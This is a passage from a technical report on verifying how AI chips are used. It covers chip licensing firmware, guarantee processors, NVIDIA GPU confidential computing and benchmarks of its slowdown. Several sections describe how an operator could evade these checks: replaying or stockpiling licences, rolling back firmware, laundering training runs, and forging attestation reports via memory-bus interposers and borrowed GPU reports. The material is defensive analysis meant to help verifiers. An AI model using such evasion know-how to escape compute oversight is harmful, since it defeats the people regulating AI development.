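With such a meter, a GPU might not need a full enclave to report its use. O'Gara and colleagues think a small cryptographic module that signs the meter's values could be enough. The module would be easier to secure than an enclave that runs arbitrary programs and would not slow the workload. But a verifier would still need to combine the signed totals from thousands of GPUs, because one chip's total reveals little about a training run spread over many.

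More detailed counters also threaten the privacy that enclaves are supposed to provide. Gloria Z cites an attack called CounterSEVeillance, in which performance counters revealed secrets from inside an enclave because the program's behaviour depended on the secret values. A meter that released only coarse totals would presumably leak less, but it would also give a classifier less information.

### Licences that run out

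Under offline licensing, a GPU works only while it has an unspent licence, a small signed file in which a regulator grants one particular GPU a set amount of computing. The operator can carry the file to a GPU that has no internet connection. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that needs only new firmware. It measures use in clock cycles, which every AI chip can count. His sample licence covers 10¹⁵ cycles, or just under six days at two billion cycles a second. The firmware would work as follows:

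1. When the GPU starts, the firmware looks for a licence that carries this GPU's identifier, the regulator's valid signature, and a serial number higher than any it has used before.
2. If there is none, the GPU does no computing.
3. If there is one, the firmware stores its serial number in permanent memory and adds the cycles to the GPU's allowance.
4. The allowance falls with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the GPU halts and the firmware looks for another licence.

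With licensing, the regulator can use its own list of licences to work out the maximum number of cycles the GPUs could have run, even if the operator reports nothing. A GPU hidden from the regulator gets no licences, and a second virtual machine draws on the same allowance as the first. But training and inference cycles count equally against the allowance, so the maximum doesn't show which kind of work the GPUs did. Petrie and Aarne suggest issuing each new licence only after auditors have received evidence that the GPU is doing permitted work. In the inference-only data centre, that evidence could be the job log.

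If the operator can restore the earlier contents of the permanent memory in step 3, the same licence works again. A chip could instead record each licence by burning a tiny fuse, but Petrie guesses that existing chips have only tens or hundreds of fuse bits to spare. At one bit per licence, 100 bits would last five years if the regulator issued a licence every 18 days, so a refusal could take up to 18 days to take effect. Alternatively, the GPU could generate a random number at each start and accept only a licence that contains it.

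An operator could also stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Before granting more, the regulator could require attested proof that the GPU had used its old ones. A third way around the system is to reinstall older firmware that doesn't require a licence. Rollback protection, which blocks firmware below a stored version number, prevents this once the operator has installed the update that introduces licensing. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot and rollback protection, and Petrie infers that the chip has most of what his design requires.

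Firmware remains a single point of failure if an attacker has laboratory equipment. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes spreading the check over thousands of small circuits inside the chip, called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data, and has its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a 128-bit random number, the regulator signs a licence for that number, and the block adds to its allowance only if the signature is valid. The blocks store only the regulator's public key, which is wired into the circuit, so they contain no secret that an attacker could extract. To bypass the licensing, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

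At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. Administering the licences is harder. In one of his calculations, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day, which would come to 20 million licences a day for the data centre with 10,000 GPUs. Computers can issue that many, but whoever holds the signing keys controls every chip. Someone who stole the keys could license unlimited use, and if the keys were lost, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to sign together.

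### A second processor that watches the first

A meter on each GPU does not show which operations went into which model. An operator could split one large training run into ten parts and declare them as ten modest runs. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are an attempt to link operations to models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research funding agency ARIA, introduced the idea. Each GPU, or group of GPUs, gets a small auditable "guarantee processor" that checks its activity against agreed rules and signs the result. A tamper-evident or tamper-responsive casing encloses the GPUs and the processor. New rules take effect only if enough of the agreed parties have signed them.

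In their companion report, Petrie and Aarne propose getting stronger guarantees by placing the guarantee processor on the path by which data enters and leaves the GPU, which they call an interlock. The most promising place is the network card, because other manufacturers could supply it without redesigning the GPU.

To count the operations behind a model, each guarantee processor keeps a table of GPUs and the number of operations each has performed. When GPU A sends data to GPU B, it also sends its table. B's guarantee processor adds any GPUs missing from its own table and, for GPUs in both tables, keeps the higher count. A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If A added this to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000 instead of 3,000. With separate entries,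 the table lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A table for a million GPUs would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that GPUs exchange during training.

The operator might still "launder" operations by saving a half-trained model and bringing it back later as fresh data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data and approve its hash, or the system could accept large amounts of outside data only after a delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, an operator would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷.

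This assumes that each guarantee processor has an accurate count of the operations its own GPU has performed. Petrie and Aarne list performance counters, the programs sent to the GPU, and power draw as possible sources, but these readings must also be trustworthy. Having the developer declare every operation and the guarantee processor repeat a random sample would partly solve this problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power to check the work of one of the GPU's 192 main computing units.

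An enclave that records GPU use for later verification can have a simpler casing than one that limits future use, because the casing only has to show inspectors whether someone has opened it. To enforce a limit, the casing has to detect an intrusion and disable the GPU before the intruder gets through, which probably requires sensors and a battery. Either casing has to let out more than a kilowatt of heat from a recent GPU.

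### How far the designs have got

| Design | What has to change | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Attested job log | Software | Companies already sell attested private inference. Researchers have tried related verification methods with a small model in a CPU enclave, but they still need tests on frontier models. |
| Trustworthy counters | Firmware, and perhaps silicon for a meter that keeps its value without power | The counters exist in current GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari leave their protection as an open engineering problem. |
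| Offline licensing in firmware | Firmware signed by the chip maker | A paper design. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. |
| Embedded security blocks | New silicon | A paper design built from standard circuit components. |
| flexHEG | Firmware, an added device or new silicon, depending on the version | A prototype that takes high-resolution power readings. The full system does not exist. |

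O'Gara and colleagues mention a commercial precedent for licensing chip features, Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy a licence to unlock certain processor functions. It protects Intel's revenue from ordinary customers, who pose a different threat from a determined state. O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licensing for AI chips as nascent, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEG modules "conceptual" and recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel.

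*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes on-chip metering as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. It cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips have them. Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar 3.7 to 7.9 years for flexHEG built into new GPUs, measured from when a manufacturer starts work until the new chips displace the old ones in frontier AI. A third-party project with $10 million to $100 million might deploy a firmware or retrofitted version in two to four years, if it proves easy to integrate with existing data centres.

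For the near term, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* favours adapting existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and reserving enclosed guarantee processors for cases that need more assurance. Adapted counters are the cheapest option but the weakest against a hostile operator. O'Gara and colleagues see the most promise in mechanisms that work on GPUs already in use, because manufacturers are producing growing numbers of unmetered chips.

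## What current GPUs offer and what they lack

NVIDIA released its first GPU enclave in 2023, for the H100 data-centre chip. NVIDIA's two later generations, Blackwell and Rubin, extend the protection to more GPUs at once. But none of these chips keeps a record of its own use that an outsider could trust.

### GPU enclaves before and after the H100

Confidential computing began on CPUs. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), it was extended to GPUs because the growth of language models moved more and more data out of the CPU's protection. Older GPUs had some of the necessary parts. NVIDIA has authenticated firmware on its data-centre GPUs since the V100, and its Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and countermeasures against deliberately induced hardware faults. But the host's administrator could still read a program's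 data in GPU memory, and the GPU could not prove to an outsider which firmware it had started.

Researchers proposed two ways to close the gap. Graviton, a Microsoft design from 2018, changes the GPU so that its command processor, which receives work from the driver, takes over managing GPU memory. Even a hostile driver then cannot reach another program's data. HIX, from 2019, leaves the GPU unchanged. It moves the driver into a CPU enclave and alters the CPU-side hardware that routes PCIe traffic, so that only this enclave can control the GPU. The H100 resembles both, with a driver inside a confidential virtual machine and new hardware in the GPU that guards its memory.

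NVIDIA first tried a more limited form of protection on Ampere GPUs, adapting an idea from film copy-protection hardware. New firmware set aside a protected part of GPU memory, but it hid data but not code, and could not stop an attacker from altering either. Customers could try it in a private preview on Microsoft Azure. The full version, for the H100, followed in July 2023 as an early-access release. NVIDIA made it generally available in 2024 with CUDA 12.4, at first for one GPU per virtual machine.

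| GPU | Link to the CPU | GPU memory | Links between GPUs | Multi-GPU support | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta to Ampere (V100, A100) | No enclave | No enclave, apart from the Ampere trial | No enclave | None | No general release |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Encrypted | Firewalled, not encrypted | Not encrypted | All eight GPUs of a server together | General since 2024 for one GPU |
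| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted | Firewalled, with no documented encryption | Encrypted | Up to eight | General for one B200 by August 2025; up to eight GPUs by mid-2026 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | Encrypted | Has no NVLink | One per virtual machine in the first release | Supported since August 2025 |
| Rubin | Encrypted | On the GPU package, as with Hopper | Encrypted | Systems of eight, and racks of 72 | Support for eight-GPU systems announced October 2026 |

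Protected PCIe, Hopper's confidential computing mode for several GPUs, has restrictions that matter for inspection. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, it works only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, the chips that connect them. They also say that one virtual machine must take all eight GPUs. Traffic over NVLink, the fast link between GPUs, stays unencrypted.

Blackwell encrypts that traffic, but NVIDIA documented the eight-GPU mode before its software supported it. Nertney and Mandakolathur described the mode in August 2025, but in release notes from the same month, NVIDIA (2025) still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine and called the limit temporary. By June 2026, Intel listed multi-GPU attestation for the B200.

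The release notes also give firmware versions for the H20 and the H800, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market under American export controls, so inspectors could find confidential computing mode on NVIDIA chips in China too. Not every Blackwell product has the mode. The DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, doesn't support it, according to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum (*Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*).

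Rubin, which NVIDIA (2026) presented in January, moves the boundary of the trusted execution environment from the server to the rack. VentureBeat describes encryption across the whole rack, which in the Vera Rubin NVL72 holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the platform alongside Hopper and Blackwell. The hardware is no longer rare, as MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* reports output of more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month.

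### Whether Blackwell encrypts its memory

Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that model weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Verma and Drean (2026), who work at the private-inference company Tinfoil, write in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the weights do not stay encrypted there.

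NVIDIA's documents support Verma and Drean's view that the B200 and B300 leave their memory unencrypted. NVIDIA says it leaves the H100's memory unencrypted because it considers memory on the same package as the GPU chip safe from everyday physical attack tools. Its release notes describe encrypted memory traffic for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the package. The B200's entry is almost identical but doesn't mention encrypted memory traffic. Asad and Grunseid's remark is weak evidence to the contrary, because they measured only speed and took the security guarantees as given. Rubin's memory is also on the package, so the same reasoning presumably applies to it.

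Encrypting GPU memory matters to the verifier mostly because the operator may have physical access to the hardware. The firewall blocks the operator's software whether or not the memory is encrypted, but an operator with a laboratory might be able to access unencrypted memory directly.

### The records that are missing

No current NVIDIA GPU produces a signed log of the jobs it ran, the energy it used or the hours it was busy. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, which suits a tenant who has to decide once whether to hand over a decryption key. The release notes recommend regular attestation, but even hourly attestation gives a verifier only a series of snapshots, with no signed record of what the GPU did between them.

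There is no trustworthy running total either, since users can reset the GPU's performance counters.

The most awkward gap is that no feature reports how the whole chip is used, let alone the whole server. NVIDIA illustrates the H100's settings with a four-GPU machine in which one GPU runs in ordinary mode, one is assigned to its own confidential virtual machine, and two are set up for multi-GPU use. Later software allows several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU. An attested GPU can therefore share a server with a GPU that is training a model with confidential mode off, and NVIDIA supports this configuration. No generation after the H100 has added reporting of resource use.

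### Why confidential computing turns the counters off

In confidential computing mode, the GPU disables all performance counters, so the verifier loses the best evidence for a usage record. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that someone who reads the counters could infer what the GPU is doing and use this as a side channel into the tenant's work. The CounterSEVeillance attack exploited this kind of leak.

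Other measurement tools fail along with the counters. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid found that CUDA's event timers, which programs normally use to time work on the GPU, could return negative values, and that NVIDIA's profiler disabled its tracing functions. Software in the enclave could still read the GPU's global timer, so it can time its own jobs but cannot break those times down by operation.

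Programmers need counters to make their code faster, so NVIDIA provides a third setting, CC-DevTools, that re-enables them. NVIDIA's descriptions of its security conflict. The NVIDIA introduction to the H100's mode describes the security protections in CC-DevTools as disabled, whereas Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the encryption and staging buffers stay on and only the counters become accessible. In either case, a verifier could not accept a GPU in this setting because, according to the NVIDIA release notes, it fails attestation. Its ready flag is also already set, so it accepts work without waiting for a check.

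The conflict may be less fundamental than it looks. NVIDIA assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine at a time, so the counters would describe only that machine's work. They endanger its secrets only if someone outside the virtual machine can read them, yet NVIDIA also blocks software inside it from reading them. A future GPU could let only attested software read the counters, and the host would learn little. Only NVIDIA can make that change, and the cloud customers who pay for confidential computing have little use for monitoring of their own workloads.

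### Who can still read power and utilisation

Some of the coarser built-in counters still work in confidential computing mode. Asad and Grunseid could read power, utilisation and memory use on a B200 with the mode on, but they do not report temperatures. While serving 64 simultaneous requests to Nemotron, a language model with 120 billion parameters, the GPU drew 712 watts at 83% utilisation, compared with 728 watts at the same utilisation with the mode off.

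Confidential computing changes who gets these readings. Once a confidential virtual machine has taken a GPU, only the driver inside that machine can use it, so a monitoring program on the host can no longer read them in the usual way. The host can also use the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that technicians use to manage a server remotely, and which can normally read a GPU's temperature and performance counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential GPUs limit this controller to anonymous information about the card's health. That may well include temperature, but they do not say which readings remain.

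Confidential computing makes it harder for a cloud provider to recognise training by its tenants. Rahman and Tajdari's method assumes the provider can read nine counters without the tenant's help, but the provider loses access to most of them when a tenant turns on confidential computing.

The same change could help a verifier who distrusts the operator, because the readings now travel from NVIDIA's signed firmware to a driver inside the enclave. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the GPU encrypt message contents on this route but not the data that organises the queue. If the launch measurement covers the driver and a monitoring program, the host can no longer easily substitute false values for power or utilisation. That would provide much of the protected path that Rahman and Tajdari ask for. The verifier would still have to trust NVIDIA's firmware, and the readings would stop whenever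 the virtual machine released the GPU.

### What the mode costs

Three benchmarks from 2026 measured how much confidential computing slows Blackwell GPUs. Each used Intel's TDX on the CPU and compared the same machine with confidential computing on and off.

| Benchmark | GPUs | Software | Loss in inference | Loss in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Up to eight B200 | SGLang and vLLM for inference, Megatron for training | 1–3% of throughput when tuned, 30–40% with unmodified software | 10–13% in 16-bit arithmetic |
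| Verma and Drean | Up to eight B300 | vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM for inference, NeMo AutoModel for training | 1% to over 100% more time between tokens | 21% of throughput for full fine-tuning, 30% for LoRA |
| NVIDIA | Eight-GPU B300 system | SGLang with patches for confidential computing | 1–7.5% of throughput | Not tested |

NVIDIA tested one model, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. With short prompts, throughput fell by more than 4% at most load levels, although NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the loss never exceeded 3.6%.

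The largest measured slowdowns from confidential computing come from light loads. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 across eight GPUs with vLLM, which had not been adapted for confidential computing. With one short request at a time, the wait between tokens more than doubled. With 32 simultaneous requests and long prompts, it rose by 49%. With software that NVIDIA had adapted, the increase was as low as about 1%.

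Confidential computing slows training more than well-tuned inference. When Asad and Grunseid trained a dense 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, it lengthened each step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. The slowdown grew to 24% with 8-bit arithmetic, because computation became faster and communication took up a larger share of each step. Verma and Drean found larger losses when fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Their results don't contradict Asad and Grunseid's, since they used different GPUs, models and software and ran each configuration only once per mode. Together, the results suggest planning for a performance loss of between 10% and 30%.

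### Where the time goes

Arithmetic runs at full speed because the GPU works on unencrypted data inside its protected memory. The delays come from communication, first of all between the CPU and the GPU.

A model's forward pass consists of many small GPU programs called kernels. In confidential computing mode, the CPU has to submit each one over an encrypted command channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission with the mode off and 15.7 with it on. A programmer can avoid most of this overhead by recording a sequence of kernels as a CUDA graph, which the CPU starts with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 kernels per step, confidential computing made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

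Real inference software falls in between. vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 submissions for each step of generating tokens:

185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

Asad and Grunseid checked this against a real run of a nine-billion-parameter model. Each step took 4.51 milliseconds with the mode off and 6.79 with it on. The 2.28-millisecond delay per step is fixed, so it matters less when each step serves more requests.

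A second delay follows each token. The CPU needs to receive the token the GPU produced, and it normally prepares the next step while that small message is in transit. In confidential computing mode, the message passes through the staging buffer and the program waits for it to arrive, which leaves the GPU idle. On an eight-billion-parameter model serving 64 requests, this cut throughput from 11,137 tokens a second to 6,805. Moving the wait to a separate worker thread removes nearly all of the loss. The same fix accounts for much of the gap between adapted and unadapted software in Verma and Drean's tests.

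The overhead of communication between GPUs is harder to remove in software. On a B200, NVLink encryption reduces bandwidth by 10–18%, and a short message takes 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Verma and Drean attribute most of this delay to bookkeeping in NVIDIA's closed firmware, because they measured a similar fixed delay on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink. With encryption on, Blackwell also can't use the NVSwitch to add up results from several GPUs, because the switch would need unencrypted data and is outside the protected area. This affects training most, since the GPUs have to combine their results at every step.

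The obstacle is larger between servers, because confidential computing blocks direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory, so data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect, and both benchmarks used at most eight GPUs. A large training run needs thousands, and its overhead in this mode could be well above 13%. Encryption built into the PCIe link would let data bypass the staging buffer, but the supporting software was not ready in mid-2026.

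These delays complicate a verifier's work in two ways. First, they lower the GPU's power draw. In the test with 64 requests, the GPU drew 543 watts in confidential mode instead of 687, because it was idle more often. A classifier trained to recognise inference on GPUs in ordinary mode might therefore misjudge the same job in confidential mode.

The other concerns the job log. A job that takes ten hours on unadapted software takes about six with the fix. An operator using the fix could log ten hours and spend almost four of them on something else, unless attested software measures the time or the launch measurement shows which version is running.

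### Why operators can leave it off

NVIDIA makes the mode optional, and the host chooses the setting. Many customers run GPUs in their own buildings and have no operator to guard against, so the mode would only slow their work and remove features. Besides the profiling tools and direct network transfers, the August 2025 release lacked CUDA's service for sharing one GPU among several processes and some ways of copying memory. The mode also requires a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines, which rules out many older servers.

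Adoption is still early, even among organisations that want the protection. VentureBeat cites a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing of any kind in production and 57% were piloting it.

A regulator that wanted every GPU to attest would therefore have to require the mode. In the data centre with 10,000 GPUs, a loss of 1–3% equals the output of 100 to 300 GPUs, which a large company could bear. With unadapted software, the company could lose the output of 3,000 to 4,000 GPUs.

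### Bare-metal servers and fleet monitoring

NVIDIA's latest confidential computing option, Confidential Bare Metal, does not require a virtual machine. It launched on 21 October 2026 for customers who rent a whole physical server and manage all of its software themselves. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), it is aimed at developers of frontier models who use other companies' data centres, and it protects models and data through hardware isolation, attestation and access control. At the same time, NVIDIA extended support for confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, and to two Rubin systems with eight GPUs each.

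That brings enclaves to the kind of machine companies use to train and serve their largest models. It also gives the tenant more freedom over what runs on it. If the tenant is the company under inspection, the verifier depends even more on a complete launch measurement, and none of the features that Sina lists would record how the machine is used.

NVIDIA is also working on attestation for many machines at once. A June talk at CC Summit (2026) covered attesting a Vera Rubin rack, with its dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches, as a single system. It also announced extensions to "fleet intelligence" and out-of-band attestation. Out-of-band requests reach the device through a separate management channel instead of the host's operating system. NVIDIA already markets its attestation services for anything from one GPU to a worldwide fleet.

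Such a service could help with the register of chips that compute accounting needs. If it also covered GPUs outside confidential computing mode, a verifier could at least identify those GPUs in a server where others run in that mode. It would still not record how much computing the GPUs had done.

### Other makers' accelerators

AMD's enclaves are mainly a feature of its CPUs. Its MI300 GPUs had no counterpart to NVIDIA's confidential computing mode. For the later MI350 series, AMD advertises verified firmware and encrypted communication between GPUs, two of the features an enclave needs.

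Google protects its own AI chips, called TPUs, in Private AI Compute, a service it announced in November 2025. The service runs Gemini models inside what Google calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves to support features on users' devices. For cloud customers who bring their own models, Google offers confidential computing with NVIDIA hardware. Sina reports that Google is extending this to servers with the B300 generation's 72-GPU racks.

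In 2024, Huawei researchers published Ascend-CC, a design for protecting models and data on the company's Ascend processors without trusting the host. As long as it remains a research design, a foreign verifier could check less in a Chinese data centre full of Ascend chips than in one that still runs NVIDIA's H20.

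## How enclave guarantees hold up when the operator owns the hardware

Confidential computing protects a customer's data from the company that hosts it. A hosting company has good reason not to attack its own servers, because customers would leave if they found out. But an operator under verification may gain a lot from cheating, can keep the machines to itself for months, and may have access to a state's laboratories. In October 2025, researchers showed that attestation reports can be forged with far fewer resources than such an operator may have.

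### What the chip makers set out to stop

A threat model is the list of attacks that a design should withstand. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that makers of CPU enclaves exclude attackers with physical access from their threat models. They assume that the data centre's owner keeps attackers away from the server. An ordinary cloud customer can accept this assumption because it has a contract with the provider and can go to court.

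NVIDIA's stated threat model goes further. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" and aim to prevent interposers on the PCIe link or on memory from leaking data or code. An interposer is a small circuit that sits between two components and lets an attacker record the signals passing between them. More sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip package to probe GPU memory, which would very likely ruin the chip. NVIDIA also leaves the protection of the virtual machine's own memory to the CPU makers, who don't promise protection against interposers.

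Some blockchain networks already use enclaves much as a verifier would. Anyone can join with a computer kept anywhere if it presents a valid attestation, and members may profit from cheating. Chuang, Seto and colleagues targeted systems of this kind in *TEE.fail*.

### Stealing keys from the memory bus

The CPU encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before sending it to the memory chips, so an interposer records only ciphertext. Two attacks showed that ciphertext can be enough to break this protection. WireTap, published in September 2025, worked against older DDR4 memory and SGX, an Intel enclave that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. In October, TEE.fail extended the attack to DDR5 memory and to the confidential virtual machines that NVIDIA's GPU enclaves depend on.

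Chuang and colleagues built such equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, while earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000. They also needed full control of the host's operating system, which an operator already has.

Researchers extracted the key that certifies an Intel server's attestation reports, even though Intel's checks rated the server as fully up to date. With this key, an operator can sign false reports on any computer. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed for the attack at about 15 minutes.

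On AMD's newer server CPUs, the researchers extracted signing keys from a common encryption library inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not stop someone from reading the bus. The keys belonged to a program, not to the Secure Processor that signs AMD's attestation reports. Wilke's doctoral dissertation describes an earlier attack that did forge those reports, using only brief access to the memory modules. Intel's enclaves mitigated that attack.

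In the last step, Chuang and colleagues used a forged Intel report and presented the NVIDIA attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own. They passed the combined check for two applications, a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, while running both without any enclave protection.

### Why the forgeries worked

These CPUs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who sees a ciphertext repeat at an address knows that the value has repeated too. If the observer also knows which values a program uses at certain moments, they can match ciphertexts to values and gradually recover a secret key without breaking the cipher. The link between CPU and GPU doesn't have this weakness, because both ends change the encryption with every message.

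Intel's earlier enclaves on personal computers encrypted memory non-deterministically and could detect tampering and replay, but they covered only 512 megabytes. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up these protections on servers to raise the limit to a terabyte.

Reports from Intel's SGX and TDX both depend on the same Intel-signed enclave, so extracting that enclave's key from a machine compromises both.

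The GPU's part in the forgery was simpler and didn't require stealing an NVIDIA key. The GPU's report includes the verifier's nonce and identifies the GPU, but not the virtual machine that requested the report. Only the CPU's report links the GPU to the virtual machine, so once the CPU's report is forged, the verifier will also accept a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere.

The operator of the inference-only data centre could train a model on all 10,000 GPUs without borrowing any reports. Each GPU would produce a genuine report, because a GPU attests regardless of which program the virtual machine runs, and the operator could add forged CPU reports that name the approved logging software. Borrowing would help only with GPUs that cannot attest themselves, such as those in ordinary mode. A verifier who compared all the reports could catch some of this borrowing, because the same GPU would appear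 in two servers.

### How the vendors responded

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice published the day the attack was disclosed, acknowledges that the attack works on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and on Xeon 6. It does not change Intel's earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD also treats such attacks as out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation.

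NVIDIA's position is less clear. The trade publication CyberInsider reported that the researchers notified Intel, AMD and NVIDIA between April and August 2025, and that all three acknowledged the findings and were evaluating mitigations. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* mentions advisories from Intel and AMD but none from NVIDIA. In June 2026, NVIDIA engineers at CC Summit still listed binding separate components to prevent relay and substitution attacks among the industry's open problems. So the gap that let one machine use another's GPU report apparently had no general fix eight months after the public disclosure.

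Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption of existing CPUs, so this weakness is permanent in those CPUs. Firmware updates can repair many other enclave flaws. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of weaknesses in SEV-SNP and TDX since 2022, and a verifier can respond to most such findings by raising the minimum firmware version it accepts.

### Lost secrets and forged reports

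Not every leak from an enclave hurts the verifier. If someone reads a tenant's model weights out of memory, the tenant loses something valuable, but the evidence about which software ran is still sound. In the inference-only data centre, the operator already owns the models, so it learns little from such a leak. A forged report is much worse for the verifier, because the forger can attribute any software to any machine.

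The distinction does not hold for signing keys, which are secrets used to prove that data is authentic. A session key in the virtual machine's memory signs each entry in the job log described earlier. An operator who read that key off the memory bus could sign false entries while both attestation reports remained genuine. Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from AMD's confidential virtual machine, so an AMD server would not protect the log either.

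Gu and colleagues looked for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without an interposer. They followed six kinds of traffic between the CPU and an H100 to see what a hostile host could read or change in shared memory.

| Traffic | Protection | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GPU's system processor (GSP), and its replies | Encrypted contents | The host can read the data that organises the queue. By changing it, the host may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. |
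| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted | Large transfers take measurably longer, which may reveal their size. |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted | The host can see when the GPU logs a fault. |
| Pages that move automatically between CPU and GPU memory | Mostly encrypted or inside protected memory | Some queue data is exposed and might let the host redirect work, though signatures on the commands may prevent this. |
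| Commands that wipe GPU memory | Signed but not encrypted | The host can read the commands and tamper with the signal that reports completion. |
| Users' programs, weights and data sent through CUDA | Presumably encrypted | Unknown, because the software is closed. |

Most of these weaknesses reveal when the GPU is active and roughly what the driver is doing, which an operator under inspection usually knows already. None of them exposes an attestation key. Gu and colleagues describe the effect as a partial loss of integrity. They reported all of the weaknesses to NVIDIA and recommend encrypting the queue data and hiding the timing differences.

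The first row matters most to a verifier because a monitoring program inside the enclave would probably get its power and utilisation readings through this queue. An operator might be able to delay or drop a reading, but could not forge one without the session key. The verifier should therefore treat a missing reading as unexplained GPU time, as it would a missing attestation.

The last row of the table records only what the protection should be. A verifier cannot check this route and has to rely on NVIDIA's claims about it.

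### When the vendor vouches for a false report

An operator who attacks the memory bus has to open machines and attach equipment, but the chip vendor, or a government with power over it, could produce false attestation reports without physical access to the machines. The vendor could sign them with a copy of a chip's secret key, if it kept one, or certify a new key that belongs to no chip. Gloria Z calls the origin of the keys the hardest part of enclaves to accept.

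*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* considers how a government might compel this. The paper says Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of the CPUs they ship. The US government could then demand them through a national security letter, a request for records that forbids the recipient to disclose it. The government issued more than 11,000 such letters in 2023. The paper acknowledges that this use of them is speculative. But the danger remains even if vendors keep no root secrets, because a vendor could certify a new key without them.

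How much this matters depends on who is inspecting whom. An American regulator checking an American company can probably trust NVIDIA and Intel not to conspire with the company. A Chinese inspector at the same site could require reports from both the CPU and the GPU, but Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so both vendors would be under the same jurisdiction. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre that uses H20s would worry less about the vendors colluding and more about the operator using interposers.

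A register of keys would offer some protection. If inspectors recorded the public key of every CPU and GPU when they first saw the machines, they could later spot a certificate for an unknown key. The register would not help them detect a vendor who had kept copies of the original secrets.

### Which remedies address which attack

| Remedy | Keys read from the memory bus | False certificates from the vendor | What it requires |
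|---|---|---|---|
| Binding reports to known machines | Weak once a known machine's key is out | Some help, through a register | Software and an endorser whom the verifier trusts |
| Memory with fresh encryption and integrity checks | Strong | None | New CPUs |
| Guards and tamper-evident enclosures | Strong if nobody has extracted the keys beforehand | None | Regular access for inspectors |
| Keys from several parties | Moderate, since the operator has to defeat each one | Strong unless the parties collude | Hardware from independent makers |
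| Open hardware designs | Little direct effect | Moderate | New chips, and a way to inspect them |

### Binding reports to known machines

An ordinary TDX report doesn't show where the computer is. Google, for example, publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines. The Ritual author points out that anyone can run this firmware in a basement and obtain a report that looks just like one from Google's cloud.

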